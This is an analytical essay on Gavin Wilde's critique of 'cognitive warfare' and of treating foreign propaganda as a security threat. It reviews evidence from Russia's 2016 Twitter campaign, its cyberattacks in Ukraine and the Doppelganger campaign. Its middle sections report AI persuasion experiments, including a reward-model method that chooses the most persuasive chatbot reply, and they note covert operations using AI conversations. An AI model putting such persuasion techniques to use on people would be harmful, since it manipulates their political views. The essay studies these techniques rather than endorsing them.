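# Gavin Wilde's critique of "cognitive warfare" and the treatment of information as a security threat

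## What is "cognitive warfare", and what does Gavin Wilde object to?

Cognitive warfare is a military concept for activities meant to affect how an adversary's people and leaders perceive, reason and decide. The usual examples are fake news sites, deepfaked videos and networks of false social media accounts. Some writers also include military exercises staged to frighten, or devices that would act directly on the brain. Cognitive security, the defensive counterpart, means protecting people's perception and judgment from deliberate manipulation. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, in *Enhancing Cognitive Security and Societal Resilience to Counter Cognitive Warfare* (2025), treats cognitive security as a task for the whole of society, with educational, technical and regulatory parts. James Giordano (2026), in *Substrate Vulnerability*, wants it to cover the neural basis of thought as well.

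Gavin Wilde is a former US intelligence official and National Security Council director who thinks that governments overrate hostile propaganda and that treating it as a security threat can do damage of its own. He writes about "propaganda" and "information warfare" rather than "cognitive warfare", but he disputes the assumption, common in much of the writing on cognitive warfare, that a foreign state can steer a population by manipulating what it sees and feels.

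### From a NATO study to an order from Congress

In Small Wars Journal's *Assessing "Cognitive Warfare"* (2025), Frank Hoffman, a retired US defence official and scholar, traces Chinese military writers' work on a "cognitive domain" to 2002, with a steep increase in 2014. NATO's interest began in 2020, when François du Cluzel, a French officer, wrote a study for the Innovation Hub, a forum sponsored by the NATO command that plans for future warfare. The study carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of that command or its member nations.

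Du Cluzel (2021) described information warfare as an attempt to control the flow of information, mostly in support of fighting. Cognitive warfare, he argued, targets how people think rather than what they think, and works by eroding trust in elections, institutions and allies. It needs no accompanying military campaign and has no natural end, such as a peace treaty. Unlike the passive audience of older propaganda, users of modern information technology help the attacker by sharing material and giving away data about themselves. Du Cluzel expected "neuro-weapons" to be used as well, and he urged NATO to recognise the "human domain" as a sixth operational domain, beside air, land, sea, space and cyber.

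NATO took up the subject without adopting the sixth domain. Its Chief Scientist gives the chronology in *Cognitive Warfare* (2025), a research report that states that it has no official standing. In 2021 NATO made "cognitive superiority" one of five long-term aims for developing its forces. In 2022 its science board declared cognitive warfare a strategic research challenge, and by April 2025 the alliance's scientists had set up 20 related research activities, with more than 200 experts from 26 allied and partner nations. Meanwhile, NATO's military planners wrote a formal Cognitive Warfare Concept. NATO currently defines cognitive warfare as the fight for cognitive superiority, carried on by military and non-military means in peace as well as war.

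The Chief Scientist's report also lists ways in which cognitive warfare differs from psychological operations (PSYOP), the established military practice of sending planned messages to an approved audience to change its attitudes or behaviour. Cognitive warfare need not have a particular audience or objective. The attacker need not know what change in behaviour will follow, and often just wants chaos. The concept seems to me too broad to be of much use in assessing results. The planners of a psychological operation can in principle find out if it influenced nobody and therefore failed, but it's hard to say what failure would look like for an operation with no chosen audience and no intended outcome.

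The US Congress has also had trouble with the definition. According to HSToday's *Pentagon Lags Behind China in Realizing Strategies for Cognitive Warfare*, the Senate Armed Services Committee complained in its report on the 2026 defence bill that the Pentagon lacked "strategic clarity" on the subject. Robert Green, an independent researcher, writes in Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare Runs on Data* (2026) that the resulting act required the Pentagon to define the term by 31 March 2026, and that the date passed with no public definition. Bonnie Rushing, an Air Force sergeant and doctoral student, and her co-authors also attribute the order to the act in Small Wars Journal's *Defining Cognitive Warfare* (2026), but they cite the committee's report, which does not bind the Pentagon as a statute does.

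Representative Trent Kelly has already proposed an amendment to the 2027 bill that would replace "military information support operations", the Pentagon's later name for PSYOP, with "Psychological and Cognitive Warfare" in the legal list of special operations activities. The amendment is in the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 ISO En Bloc 1*.

### What proponents say is new

Hardly anyone claims that the activity itself is new. Tanna Krewson (2025), the architect of NATO's concept, concedes outright in *The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept* that it is not. She argues that the differences now are the speed and reach of technology and a growing understanding of the brain. She asks readers to imagine an adversary with access to their smartwatch data. Propagandists have always chosen whom to address, but this attacker could also use a raised heart rate, late at night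 or after a quarrel, to identify when a person's judgment was weakest and send an inflammatory message at that moment.

Krewson argues that AI makes cognitive warfare possible on a large scale by quickly doing work that once took a troll farm many hours. She relies on New York Times reporting about GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose leaked documents describe a system that mines social media profiles and generates propaganda tailored to them. She wants cognitive warfare treated as a separate concept because NATO's defences protect the armed forces fairly well but civil society poorly, while the alliance's ability to fight depends on public support. She considers existing tools, such as regulation and law enforcement, fragmented and slow.

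Krewson's evidence is weaker than her argument. The smartwatch attack is hypothetical, and she offers no case of anyone carrying it out. Her main historical example is the 2013 chemical attack at Ghouta, Syria, after which Russian outlets spread doubts about who was responsible and the United States backed away from air strikes. Krewson treats the US retreat as a result of those doubts. But she also mentions public mistrust left over from the Iraq War, and she doesn't try to separate its effect from that of the Russian coverage.

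Krewson also describes a 2023 NATO simulation event at which most national representatives said their country needed to address cognitive warfare, while very few felt personally vulnerable to it. She concludes that people fail to see their own weakness, but the responses could equally mean that they overestimate other people's.

Rushing and colleagues make a better case for a separate concept, because they tie cognitive warfare to decision-making rather than persuasion. They define it as a sustained contest over human decision-making and judge it by how well each side completes the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the "OODA loop", a model from the US Air Force colonel John Boyd). While PSYOP succeeds when attitudes or behaviour change, a cognitive attack can succeed without changing any beliefs, for example by flooding a headquarters with contradictory reports until its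 staff hesitate. On this view, analysts should measure delays, reversed decisions and recovery time.

That distinction is real in theory, but the authors have trouble applying it. Their worked example is set in an invented country. For Taiwan, they cite more than 45,000 fake accounts detected in 2025, up from 28,216 the year before, and 2.3 million pieces of disinformation. These figures measure the attacker's activity. They don't show whether it delayed or worsened anyone's decisions in Taiwan, which is the test the authors propose.

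Green would build the definition around personal data instead. He thinks cognitive warfare differs from propaganda in its precision, which comes from profiling individuals. He therefore counts the theft of records from the US government's personnel office and the credit bureau Equifax as preparation for cognitive warfare. Under his definition, children's privacy rules and the review of foreign investments would become "cognitive defense". He says the definition matters because whoever writes it also decides which agencies get the mission.

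### The dispute over the name

Hoffman defends the term with some reservations. He prefers "cognitive" to "information" or "influence" because it describes the target and the desired effect. He is less fond of "warfare", and he doubts that du Cluzel's distinction between what people think and how they think is valid or useful. His own definition broadens over the article. It first covers messages and nonviolent methods used against leaders or populations, and later adds efforts to improve one's own side's decision-making, which could include brain-computer interfaces for commanders.

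Hoffman would keep the military label mainly because of what China and Russia plan to do in wartime. Chinese authors write about confusing enemy commanders and weakening troops' will to fight. Russian theorists have long discussed "reflexive control", feeding an opponent tailored information so that he chooses, apparently freely, the course that suits you. Hoffman concedes that if these states only wanted to manipulate civilians, there would be a strong argument that "warfare" over-militarises the problem and distorts the search for solutions. Wilde's worry about remedies starts from a similar argument.

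Matt Armstrong, who writes on the history of US public diplomacy, replied with *"Cognitive Warfare" fails the cognitive test* in his MountainRunner newsletter. He can't see what the term adds to "political warfare", which the diplomat George Kennan defined in 1948 as the use of every means short of war to achieve national objectives. Kennan's version included alliances and economic aid, which Hoffman's starting definition doesn't mention. Hoffman's definition also seeks an advantage in the cognitive domain *or* some political outcome, which suggests that the advantage is worth having for its own sake. Armstrong shows that winning people over may not change what they do with the example of a bombmaker arrested in Kandahar, who said he was building bombs to earn enough to move his family to the United States.

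Armstrong is also unimpressed by the appeal to new technology. In 1898 the president of Harvard was already warning that the telegraph, the telephone and twice-daily newspapers had made the American public more inflammable. Alarm about new media is old, but that doesn't make it wrong this time, and Armstrong doesn't claim it does. He thinks Washington has neglected this kind of conflict for decades while its adversaries bypassed its military defences.

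Cole Livieratos, an Army officer speaking for himself rather than for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, observes in its *Is Cognitive Warfare Dead on Arrival?* that PSYOP applied to conventional war looks almost exactly like what is now called cognitive warfare. But he considers the debate over whether cognitive warfare is new largely a distraction. He objects that a new label lets the military avoid asking why its earlier influence programmes failed.

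Livieratos names four obstacles. The first is measurement. So many things affect an enemy commander in combat that nobody can attribute a slow decision to a particular message, which is a direct problem for the measure Rushing and her co-authors propose. The second is that the public dislikes the work. In a CBS News poll of February 2002, five months after the September 11 attacks, 74% of Americans disapproved of the government using disinformation or false stories. Third, programmes with no provable results and little public support are easy to cut, and Congress reduced the military's information operations budget by 74% between 2009 and 2015. Fourth, no single organisation inside the Pentagon is responsible for the activity or protects its budget. Livieratos adds that effects nobody can measure may still be real and significant.

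Hoffman, Armstrong and Livieratos disagree about the name, but they all think influence deserves serious attention from the state. Wilde has a more basic objection, because he doubts how much hostile influence achieves.

### Wilde's career and his three claims

Wilde worked for more than a decade in the system he now criticises. His curriculum vitae, *Gavin Wilde*, lists him as a Defense Department analyst from 2009 to 2021, managing a staff of more than 80. In 2018 and 2019 he was the National Security Council's director for Russia, Baltic and Caucasus affairs, where he coordinated the government's efforts against Russian "malign influence", including work on election security. He says he also worked with the analysts and officials who assessed Kremlin-backed operations against US elections.

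Wilde joined the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, in 2022. Carnegie's *Gavin Wilde* page now describes him as a former fellow and lists a fellowship at Defense Priorities, another think tank, and an adjunct post at Johns Hopkins University. Defense Priorities' own page, *Gavin Wilde*, still lists him as a non-resident fellow, but it may be out of date because it includes a Carnegie title he no longer holds.

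When Wilde arrived at Carnegie, he sounded closer to the people he would later criticise. In *New Scholar Spotlight*, Wilde (2022) recalled watching Soviet tanks advance on the television tower in Lithuania's capital in 1991 and wondering why anyone would send tanks there. He wrote that the United States had emerged from the Cold War complacent about information. It had worried about securing networks but had thought too little about what the information age might do to democratic politics, and the effects reached deeper into the "cognitive and sociological realms" than officials had allowed for. He said national security structures built for hard-power problems would have to evolve to examine those effects.

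A proponent of cognitive warfare could have agreed with most of that. By 2024 his emphasis was very different, as two of his titles from that year indicate: "From Panic to Policy", a *Texas National Security Review* article with a subtitle about the limits of foreign propaganda, and "Fear of Russian Propaganda and Faith in Democracy: A Zero-Sum Game". In the 2022 profile, he had already called for a wider range of disciplines and insisted that democratic institutions not be traded away, and both concerns fit his later work. But he was no longer confident that security agencies had underrated the threat.

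Wilde makes three main claims. First, the science of persuasion is too unsettled to support the belief that propaganda reliably changes what people think and do. Second, hostile states are less able to steer foreign publics than Western governments fear. Third, treating the defense of minds as a security task can damage free expression and the trust that democracy depends on.

None of the 12 publications on Wilde's curriculum vitae has "cognitive warfare" or "cognitive security" in its title. He uses the terms "propaganda", "malign foreign influence" and, for a course he taught, "information conflict". Applying his argument to cognitive warfare therefore extends it, and how well it applies depends on the definition used. Krewson describes adversaries engineering the emotions and identities of whole populations, which is the sort of claim Wilde disputes. Rushing and her co-authors describe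 attacks that can work by making a headquarters hesitate, and doubts about mass persuasion don't settle whether such attacks are possible.

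## Does the evidence show that propaganda changes minds?

Wilde's first claim, that the science of persuasion is unsettled, is well supported. His inference from it, that foreign propagandists probably can't control how their material affects people, is weaker. Experiments since 2025 have shown that AI chatbots can shift people's political opinions substantially within minutes, provided those people agree to talk.

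### Counting falsehoods and explaining belief

Wilde (2022), in *The Problem With Defining "Disinformation"*, revisits a dispute of the 1940s and 1950s over the word "information". Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wanted to solve engineering problems in sending and compressing messages. He measured information in bits, each a choice between one and zero, and left meaning out, so a true sentence and a false one can take up the same number of bits. Critics complained that he had ignored context and interpretation, but they had no mathematical model to match his. Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, was more ambitious, but it spread into so many fields that by the 1980s it had largely collapsed as a single theory.

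Wilde sees a similar split in work on disinformation. Researchers can count posts, trace shares and sort accounts into clusters, which has helped them expose campaigns. They are much less able to explain why anyone accepts a false story, because that depends on psychology, politics and economics. Wilde worries that they will define the problem by what their tools can measure. He quotes David Omand, a former head of Britain's signals intelligence service, who thinks that "we are currently much better at counting examples of online human behaviour" than at explaining them.

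The history of information theory is only an analogy and proves nothing about propaganda. But the warning about measurement is sound, and some proponents of cognitive warfare accept it. Rushing and colleagues, who want to judge attacks by their effect on decisions, acknowledge that figures for exposure and engagement can't show that an attack affected anyone's thinking.

### The direct-effects model and its return

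In 2022 Wilde wrote that falsehoods were spreading at an unprecedented pace, and he credited the people exposing them with some success. In *From Panic to Policy* (2024), he is more sceptical that falsehoods have much effect.

Wilde traces the fear of propaganda to the direct-effects model, the idea that a media message has a powerful and uniform effect on its audience. The journalist Walter Lippmann and several contemporaries had helped rally Americans behind the First World War and came away with little faith in the public's ability to resist manipulation. Harold Lasswell, a communications theorist, urged US officials to protect democracy by systematically manipulating their own citizens. Later scholars caricatured the model as a "hypodermic needle" or "magic bullet". The sociologist Joseph Klapper argued that media mostly reinforce the views people already have, and researchers gradually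 stopped trying to prove uniform effects.

Researchers who rejected the hypodermic needle model went on to study other media effects: agenda-setting (influence over which issues people think about), priming (influence over the standards by which people judge a politician) and framing (influence over how people interpret an issue). Wilde mentions this change, but it poses a problem for his argument. Refuting the hypodermic needle model doesn't rule out that a foreign campaign could make immigration more prominent in an election without changing anyone's opinion of it.

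In Wilde's account, big data revived the old model. Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm, harvested data from millions of Facebook users and sold it to political campaigns. In 2023 members of Congress raised similar fears about TikTok. Such fears rest on the belief that enough data about a person will reveal how to influence them. Wilde objects that somebody still has to decide what counts as data, that online behaviour is only part of a person's life, and that any large database contains coincidental patterns. Platforms and advertisers profit from the belief in data's influence, even though researchers dispute how much digital advertising increases sales.

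In *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) make a related criticism of military targeting. Armed forces use sensors to build a digital representation of the enemy that records what he does but not why he fights. During the Vietnam War, US forces used sensors in the jungles of Laos to look for North Vietnamese supply lines, but the enemy easily fooled the sensors. The parallel with propaganda is loose, but the missing information should matter even more to a propagandist, because he has to influence the enemy's motives, while a missile can destroy a target without anyone understanding them.

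The largest test of personal data in AI persuasion supports Wilde. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 AI models argue with nearly 77,000 British adults about 707 political issues. In some conversations the model knew the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it. Other versions also used details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. These results count against Green's view that profiling individuals is what makes cognitive warfare distinctive. They don't settle whether Krewson's imagined smartwatch attack would work, because that attack depends on catching people at a weak moment.

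### Can propagandists succeed without understanding why?

Wilde's central inference in the 2024 article is that if the relationship between people and media is still a mystery to researchers, "it is likely no more scrutable to foreign adversaries". But people often get results they can't explain, as when sailors prevented scurvy with citrus fruit long before anyone had heard of vitamin C.

Hackenburg and colleagues did something similar with persuasion in 2025. They used 56,283 conversations to train a "reward model" to predict how much each possible reply would shift the other person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This required no theory of why those replies worked. The method added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open-source models. It raised one small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching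 a far larger commercial model.

It did need feedback, which the researchers got by asking every participant's opinion before and after the conversation. A foreign agency posting under false names sees likes and shares, which don't reveal whether anyone changed their mind. It could run its own surveys and experiments, and it might ignore the ethical rules that restrain academics. Wilde's inference therefore needs amending. Adversaries don't need to know why a message works, but they do need a reliable way to tell whether it works, and they may find one.

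Wilde also reaches a stronger conclusion than his evidence allows. He quotes the Hewlett Foundation's judgement that the political impact of online propaganda "remains an open question", and then writes that this suggests people are "far less impressionable than presumed". If the science is unsettled, officials have no grounds for assuming either that propaganda works or that it fails.

### Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016

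Wilde's most important evidence is a study of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts during the 2016 election. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, followed 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter details. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them in three waves between April and October and asked after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected all 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed over eight months and picked out those from accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian.

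Eady and colleagues estimate that the campaign could have reached 32 million American users. But 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the material mostly went to people who already favoured Donald Trump.

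The researchers then compared each person's later answers with their earlier ones. Exposure had no meaningful relationship with changes in ideology, in positions on eight policy issues, or in how far apart people thought the candidates were. For 17 of 18 outcomes, they could rule out anything larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered a small effect. For votes, they estimated that exposure was associated with a 0.18-point decrease in support for Trump, with a 90% interval from a 1.15-point decrease to a 0.78-point increase.

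The top of that interval is almost exactly Trump's margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points. The vote estimate alone therefore can't rule out an effect big enough to matter there, though Hillary Clinton would have needed other states too. Eady and colleagues base their case on the combination of concentrated exposure, a partisan audience, heavy competition from domestic sources and no detectable change, rather than on that estimate. They also point out that even well-targeted political advertising has tiny effects, of around 0.7 points.

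The researchers acknowledge the study's limits. They knew which posts appeared in a person's feed but not which ones the person read, and exposure was not randomly assigned. The data cover only Twitter and exclude Russia's alleged hacking of political opponents and release of their material.

Slow or indirect effects are even harder to detect. The agency was already active in 2015, so the opinions people gave in April 2016 may have reflected earlier exposure. Most exposure came through retweets by ordinary users, and a story that spreads this way can be repeated on television or in conversation. If it influenced people who never saw the original post, comparing exposed and unexposed users would not show the effect. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have come from convincing Americans that it had succeeded.

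None of this is evidence that the posts changed votes. An earlier study by Damian Ruck and colleagues (2019) found that the agency's Twitter activity predicted US election polls, but that doesn't show that the posts affected the polls. Eady and colleagues had the better design because they tracked individuals.

Wilde also relies on experiments run on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election. He reports that significant changes to people's experience of the platforms did not significantly alter their attitudes or polarisation. Experiments avoid much of the uncertainty that arises because people choose what they see. But these tested the platforms rather than foreign propaganda, and views formed over years may not respond to changes to the platforms during one election.

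Some researchers think critics like Wilde misdescribe their work. Zarine Kharazian and colleagues at the University of Washington make that complaint in the title of a 2024 response to criticism of misinformation research. Wilde cites the response in a note to his statement that the field has no consensus, but he doesn't answer it. The complaint partly applies to his article. He stresses that recent studies have failed to find a "uniform" causal relationship between online media and major changes in attitudes, but he also says that scholars stopped expecting uniform effects decades ago. Evidence that propaganda affects only some people, under some conditions, would count against the hypodermic needle model much more than against the officials he criticises.

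### Why people accept falsehoods

Wilde draws on the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier to explain why propaganda might fail. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier argues that people ignore most attempts to sway them, whether from advertisers, politicians or propagandists. He thinks failing to accept true information harms people more than believing false information does.

The philosopher Dan Williams tries to explain why some falsehoods do take hold. He distinguishes beliefs that people happen to have, which they are open to revising, from beliefs they want to have. A voter who has misremembered the unemployment rate will probably accept a correction, but one who wants to believe that his party was cheated will look for somebody to justify the belief. Williams describes a "marketplace of rationalizations", in which people compete to supply such justifications in return for money, attention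 and status.

Both accounts make the audience less passive than the direct-effects model does, but they differ on how much propagandists can achieve. Propagandists mostly waste their time if Mercier is right, whereas Williams's theory suggests they can find people who want what they offer. They may not create the wish to believe that an election was stolen, but a convincing forged document could sustain the belief when it might have faded. Williams's theory supports Wilde's advice to look at why people want certain falsehoods, but it also implies that the people who supply them matter.

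Evidence can weaken even beliefs that people seem to want. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with 955 people in which an AI model used facts to argue against a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief that the participant held. Their confidence in the belief fell significantly, and it made no significant difference whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert.

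Changing people's beliefs may not change what they do. In *Cognitive warfare*, a sceptical article in the European Journal of International Security, Samuel Žilinčík (2026) criticises the assumption in much of the literature that people think something and then act on it. He draws on affective science, the study of emotions and moods, to argue that emotion usually supplies the motive. Fear makes people seek safety, and humiliation makes them seek revenge. He would replace "cognitive warfare" with narrower terms such as "fear-based subversion", and then check whether a campaign had produced fear.

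Žilinčík shares Wilde's doubt that digital tools give anyone much control over other people's minds. His argument also suggests an effect that the Twitter study didn't measure. Eady and colleagues asked about policies, candidates and votes, but Russian posts could have made committed partisans angrier without changing those answers. Žilinčík doesn't show that this happened, and he accepts that people often feel an emotion without acting on it. But he is more confident than Wilde that emotions have consistent effects. If people are as "self-contradictory, paradoxical, and unpredictable" as Wilde says, Žilinčík's programme would be difficult to carry out.

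### What the AI experiments add

Wilde wrote his 2024 article before the largest experiments on persuasion by AI. In the 2025 British study, a conversation with an AI moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points out of 100, and reading a 200-word message from an AI moved it by roughly 7. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to one model, GPT-4o, remained. These results are evidence against the idea, which a reader could take from Wilde, that people's political views hardly move.

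Preferences between candidates seem to move less than opinions on policy. Hause Lin and colleagues recruited about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is about four times the average effect of political advertisements in 2016 and 2020. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger. About a third of the effect lasted for weeks, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*.

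In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then tested AI against skilled people, including 56 elite debaters who had cash incentives and time to prepare. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. It won by making far more factual claims. When the researchers restricted it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This success is also unexplained, because the researchers can't say why more claims persuade people.

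These experiments also pose a problem for Mercier. Participants were poor at noticing when a persuader made false claims, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. But lying brought no clear advantage. In the 2025 study, telling a model to invent information made it slightly less persuasive, though the difference was not statistically significant. People may be better at judging the speaker than the claim. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting economic misconceptions when people thought it was politically biased. A propagandist can avoid this loss of persuasiveness by hiding his identity.

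The effects also fade. The 2026 team contacted participants again five to ten months after their policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

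All these people had agreed to take part in a study, and those in the 2026 policy experiments typically talked for 14 minutes. Lin's participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the results might not carry over to real politics. A foreign campaign has to find an audience and hold its attention against competing content. If one adult in a hundred had a conversation like those in the 2026 experiments, and 1.9 points of the effect lasted, the national average would move by about 0.02 points. Repeated conversations might do more, but researchers have not yet established whether the effects accumulate.

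This gap between persuading a willing listener and influencing a whole public is the best defence of Wilde's position, but it may narrow. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations already use AI for two-way conversations. Those operations must still find people willing to talk to a stranger, whereas popular chatbots have hundreds of millions of weekly users, some of whom ask about politics. The researchers warn that the companies behind such chatbots could decide which positions their chatbots promote. A government that controlled one of these companies could reach a foreign public without fake accounts, and the Twitter data from 2016 have little bearing on that possibility.

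## Are hostile states as good at influence as is feared?

Wilde, a Russia specialist, thinks Western governments have mistaken Russia's ambitions for abilities. The record supports him on most of Russia's methods. His argument is weaker on the theft and leaking of genuine documents, because established news organisations then bring the material to their own audiences.

People arguing about foreign influence often fail to distinguish between what a state intends, how much it does, how many people it reaches and what effect it has on them. A writer in Lawfare, for example, called Russia's online efforts in 2016 "largely successful" and cited Facebook's estimate that about 126 million people may have seen content from the Internet Research Agency. That figure covers possible reach and does not measure the content's effect.

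### A doctrine that grew out of fear

Wilde and Sherman (2023), in *No Water's Edge*, argue that Russia wages information warfare mainly to keep its regime in power. They trace this approach back to the tsarist secret police, who assumed that internal threats came from foreign plots. Soviet leaders couldn't admit that opposition might arise among the people they claimed to represent, so they blamed foreigners too. George Kennan saw in 1947 that the Kremlin found the foreign enemy useful as well as frightening.

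Russian officials use "information security" to mean both protecting networks from hackers and controlling news and opinions that might destabilise the country. After Russians protested against election-rigging in 2011, Vladimir Putin said that Hillary Clinton had given the opposition its signal. The Internet Research Agency began by harassing opposition bloggers inside Russia, and its methods were only later used against Ukraine, NATO and the United States.

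Wilde and Sherman therefore advise governments to treat Russian information operations as signs of Russia's vulnerability at home more than its strength abroad. They also note that the KGB mounted at least 20 operations against the exiled writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn in the mid-1970s and largely wasted the effort. The agencies that succeeded it have a history of infighting and run overlapping, uncoordinated campaigns.

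The history is good evidence about motive, but a frightened government can still be capable, and may take more risks. Wilde and Sherman also think that Putin's agencies mostly want to fill international debate with so many contradictory stories that none prevails. If so, a campaign could succeed even if few foreigners believed a particular Russian story.

### Theory and capability

Wilde's *Assess Russia's Cyber Performance Without Repeating Its Past Mistakes* (War on the Rocks, 2022) describes how Russian strategists misread NATO's 1999 air campaign against Serbia. They saw Western television full of Serbian atrocities, read leaks about cyber weapons that NATO had not used, and concluded that the United States had mastered a new kind of war in which digital propaganda and cyberattacks would soon rival bombs. But American military reviewers called their own side's information operations "perhaps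 the greatest failure of the war". NATO had left enemy communications open and had not stopped the Serbian government's propaganda.

Russian theorists built part of their doctrine on an ability that the United States didn't have. Wilde thinks Western analysts then made a similar mistake about Russia. In 2013 Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff, published an essay about the unrest he believed the West could cause through information networks. Western commentators mistook his warning for a Russian plan and called it a doctrine.

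Wilde also doubts the science behind Russian thinking. His 2022 New Lines Magazine article, *In Russia's Information War, a New Field of Study Gains Traction*, profiles Aleksandr Starunskiy, whom Russian investigative journalists identified as a senior military intelligence officer involved in disinformation. Starunskiy wrote his 1998 dissertation in "acmeology", a post-Soviet discipline that tries to model how people reach the peak of their professional ability. He applied it to soldiers' susceptibility to enemy messages. Wilde thinks acmeology and information warfare both appeal to Moscow because they impose a mechanical order on confusing human behaviour.

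One officer's dissertation is weak evidence about a whole state, and Wilde doesn't know whether Starunskiy's ideas influenced how Russia trained its troops. Operations based on a bad theory could also still work. The results of Russia's past operations are better evidence of how good it is at influence.

### What happened to the cyberwar in Ukraine?

Russia's cyberattacks at the start of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine did less damage than many Western observers expected. The Atlantic Council's *Confronting Russia's Cyber Power* (2025) describes an expected "kill strike" that would instantly plunge Ukraine into darkness. Russian hackers disrupted satellite communications and wiped data from Ukrainian organisations, but they did not black out the country, and Russia coordinated its cyberattacks badly with its fighting on the ground.

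Wilde offered three explanations in a Carnegie paper that year. First, Russia's Information Operations Troops were only six to eight years old and seemed better prepared for counterpropaganda than for cyberattacks. Second, the best hackers worked for rival intelligence agencies, which specialised in spying and subversion rather than supporting an advancing army. Third, the Kremlin planned the invasion so secretly and badly that it wasted the opening days, which Russian theorists consider decisive.

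Wilde presents these as hypotheses and allows for others. Ukraine had been under Russian cyberattack for years and may have learned to defend itself. Western warnings in spring 2022 may have neutralised two tools apparently designed to disrupt electricity grids and industrial controls. Russia's security service, the FSB, may have spared infrastructure that Russia expected to need as an occupier. If so, the lack of damage was partly a choice and is weaker evidence that Russia was unable to cause it.

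Experts were still divided when the US research organisation CNA reviewed the debate in *Assessing Russian Cyber and Information Warfare in Ukraine* (2023). Some focused on evidence of Russian cyber activity, while others asked whether it had made a strategic difference. The Atlantic Council still considers Russia a persistent and serious cyber threat.

Russia's disappointing cyberwar in Ukraine provides little direct evidence about propaganda. Software that wipes a ministry's computers doesn't need to persuade anyone, and it may fail simply because the ministry kept backups. But in *Russia's Countervalue Cyber Approach* (2024), Wilde argues that Russia aimed its cyberattacks overwhelmingly at civilian infrastructure to demoralise Ukraine's leaders and public. He finds that they backfired and produced "a digital rally-round-the-flag effect". This is good evidence against trying to break the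 will of a country under invasion. It doesn't carry over easily to covert propaganda, because people who don't know that a foreign state is addressing them have no attacker to rally against.

### Doppelganger

Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that began in 2022, is a better test of propaganda. It aimed mainly to weaken foreign support for Ukraine. The Social Design Agency, a Moscow contractor working for Putin's presidential administration, copied the websites of newspapers such as the Washington Post and Germany's Bild. It put one false story on each copy and linked the other headlines to the real newspaper. Its staff then posted comments on social media to draw readers to the copies.

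The contractors also invented news sites. DFRLab's *Doppelganger* (2024) describes some that targeted LGBTQ+ people, Texas farm workers and Jewish Americans. The German Foreign Office found that the campaign used large language models to write articles and social media posts, bought advertisements on Facebook and made short videos for YouTube and TikTok. In September 2024 the U.S. Justice Department announced that it was seizing 32 internet domains connected with the campaign.

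Meanwhile, an anonymous source had given about 3,000 of the agency's files to German and Estonian journalists. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, studied the files and discussed his findings on a Lawfare podcast, Jurecic, Rid and Patja's *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation* (2024).

Finabel (2025), a European military research body, repeats an estimate from the leaked files that the agency produced about 40,000 pieces of content and 33.9 million comments between January and April 2024. Rid puts the agency's staff at slightly more than 100. On those figures, each employee would have posted about 2,800 comments a day, so either software did most of the posting or somebody inflated the total. BayLfV, Bavaria's domestic intelligence service, counted 7,445 items of disinformation, of which 58% targeted Germany or France. Output fell around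 Russia's Victory Day holiday.

The evidence on reach is much less impressive. Cold War propagandists tried to trick journalists, because a newspaper that printed a forgery would carry it to all its readers. The Social Design Agency instead copied the appearance of newspapers, and Rid says the audience it could build for itself was tiny compared with the newspapers' own.

Rid couldn't establish what effect the campaign had on the people who did see it. The agency picked up themes that were already popular, which makes its contribution hard to separate from the domestic argument. It also claimed credit so carelessly that he would not accept its documents as proof of influence.

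Those documents reveal more about how the agency dealt with its sponsors. One spreadsheet listed 163 press reports about its work. In some internal reports, the agency boasted about Western exposure before giving any figures for its own activity. A promotional video made for the presidential administration mentioned the exposure in its first sentence, along with the name "Doppelganger". Rid concludes that the agency's most important audience was the Kremlin. Its managers could more easily show their client that Germans were worried about the agency than prove that it had changed German opinion.

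In *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) similarly conclude from the leaked files that some Western analysts overestimated the campaign's impact, and that the agency exploited Western countermeasures to strengthen its position.

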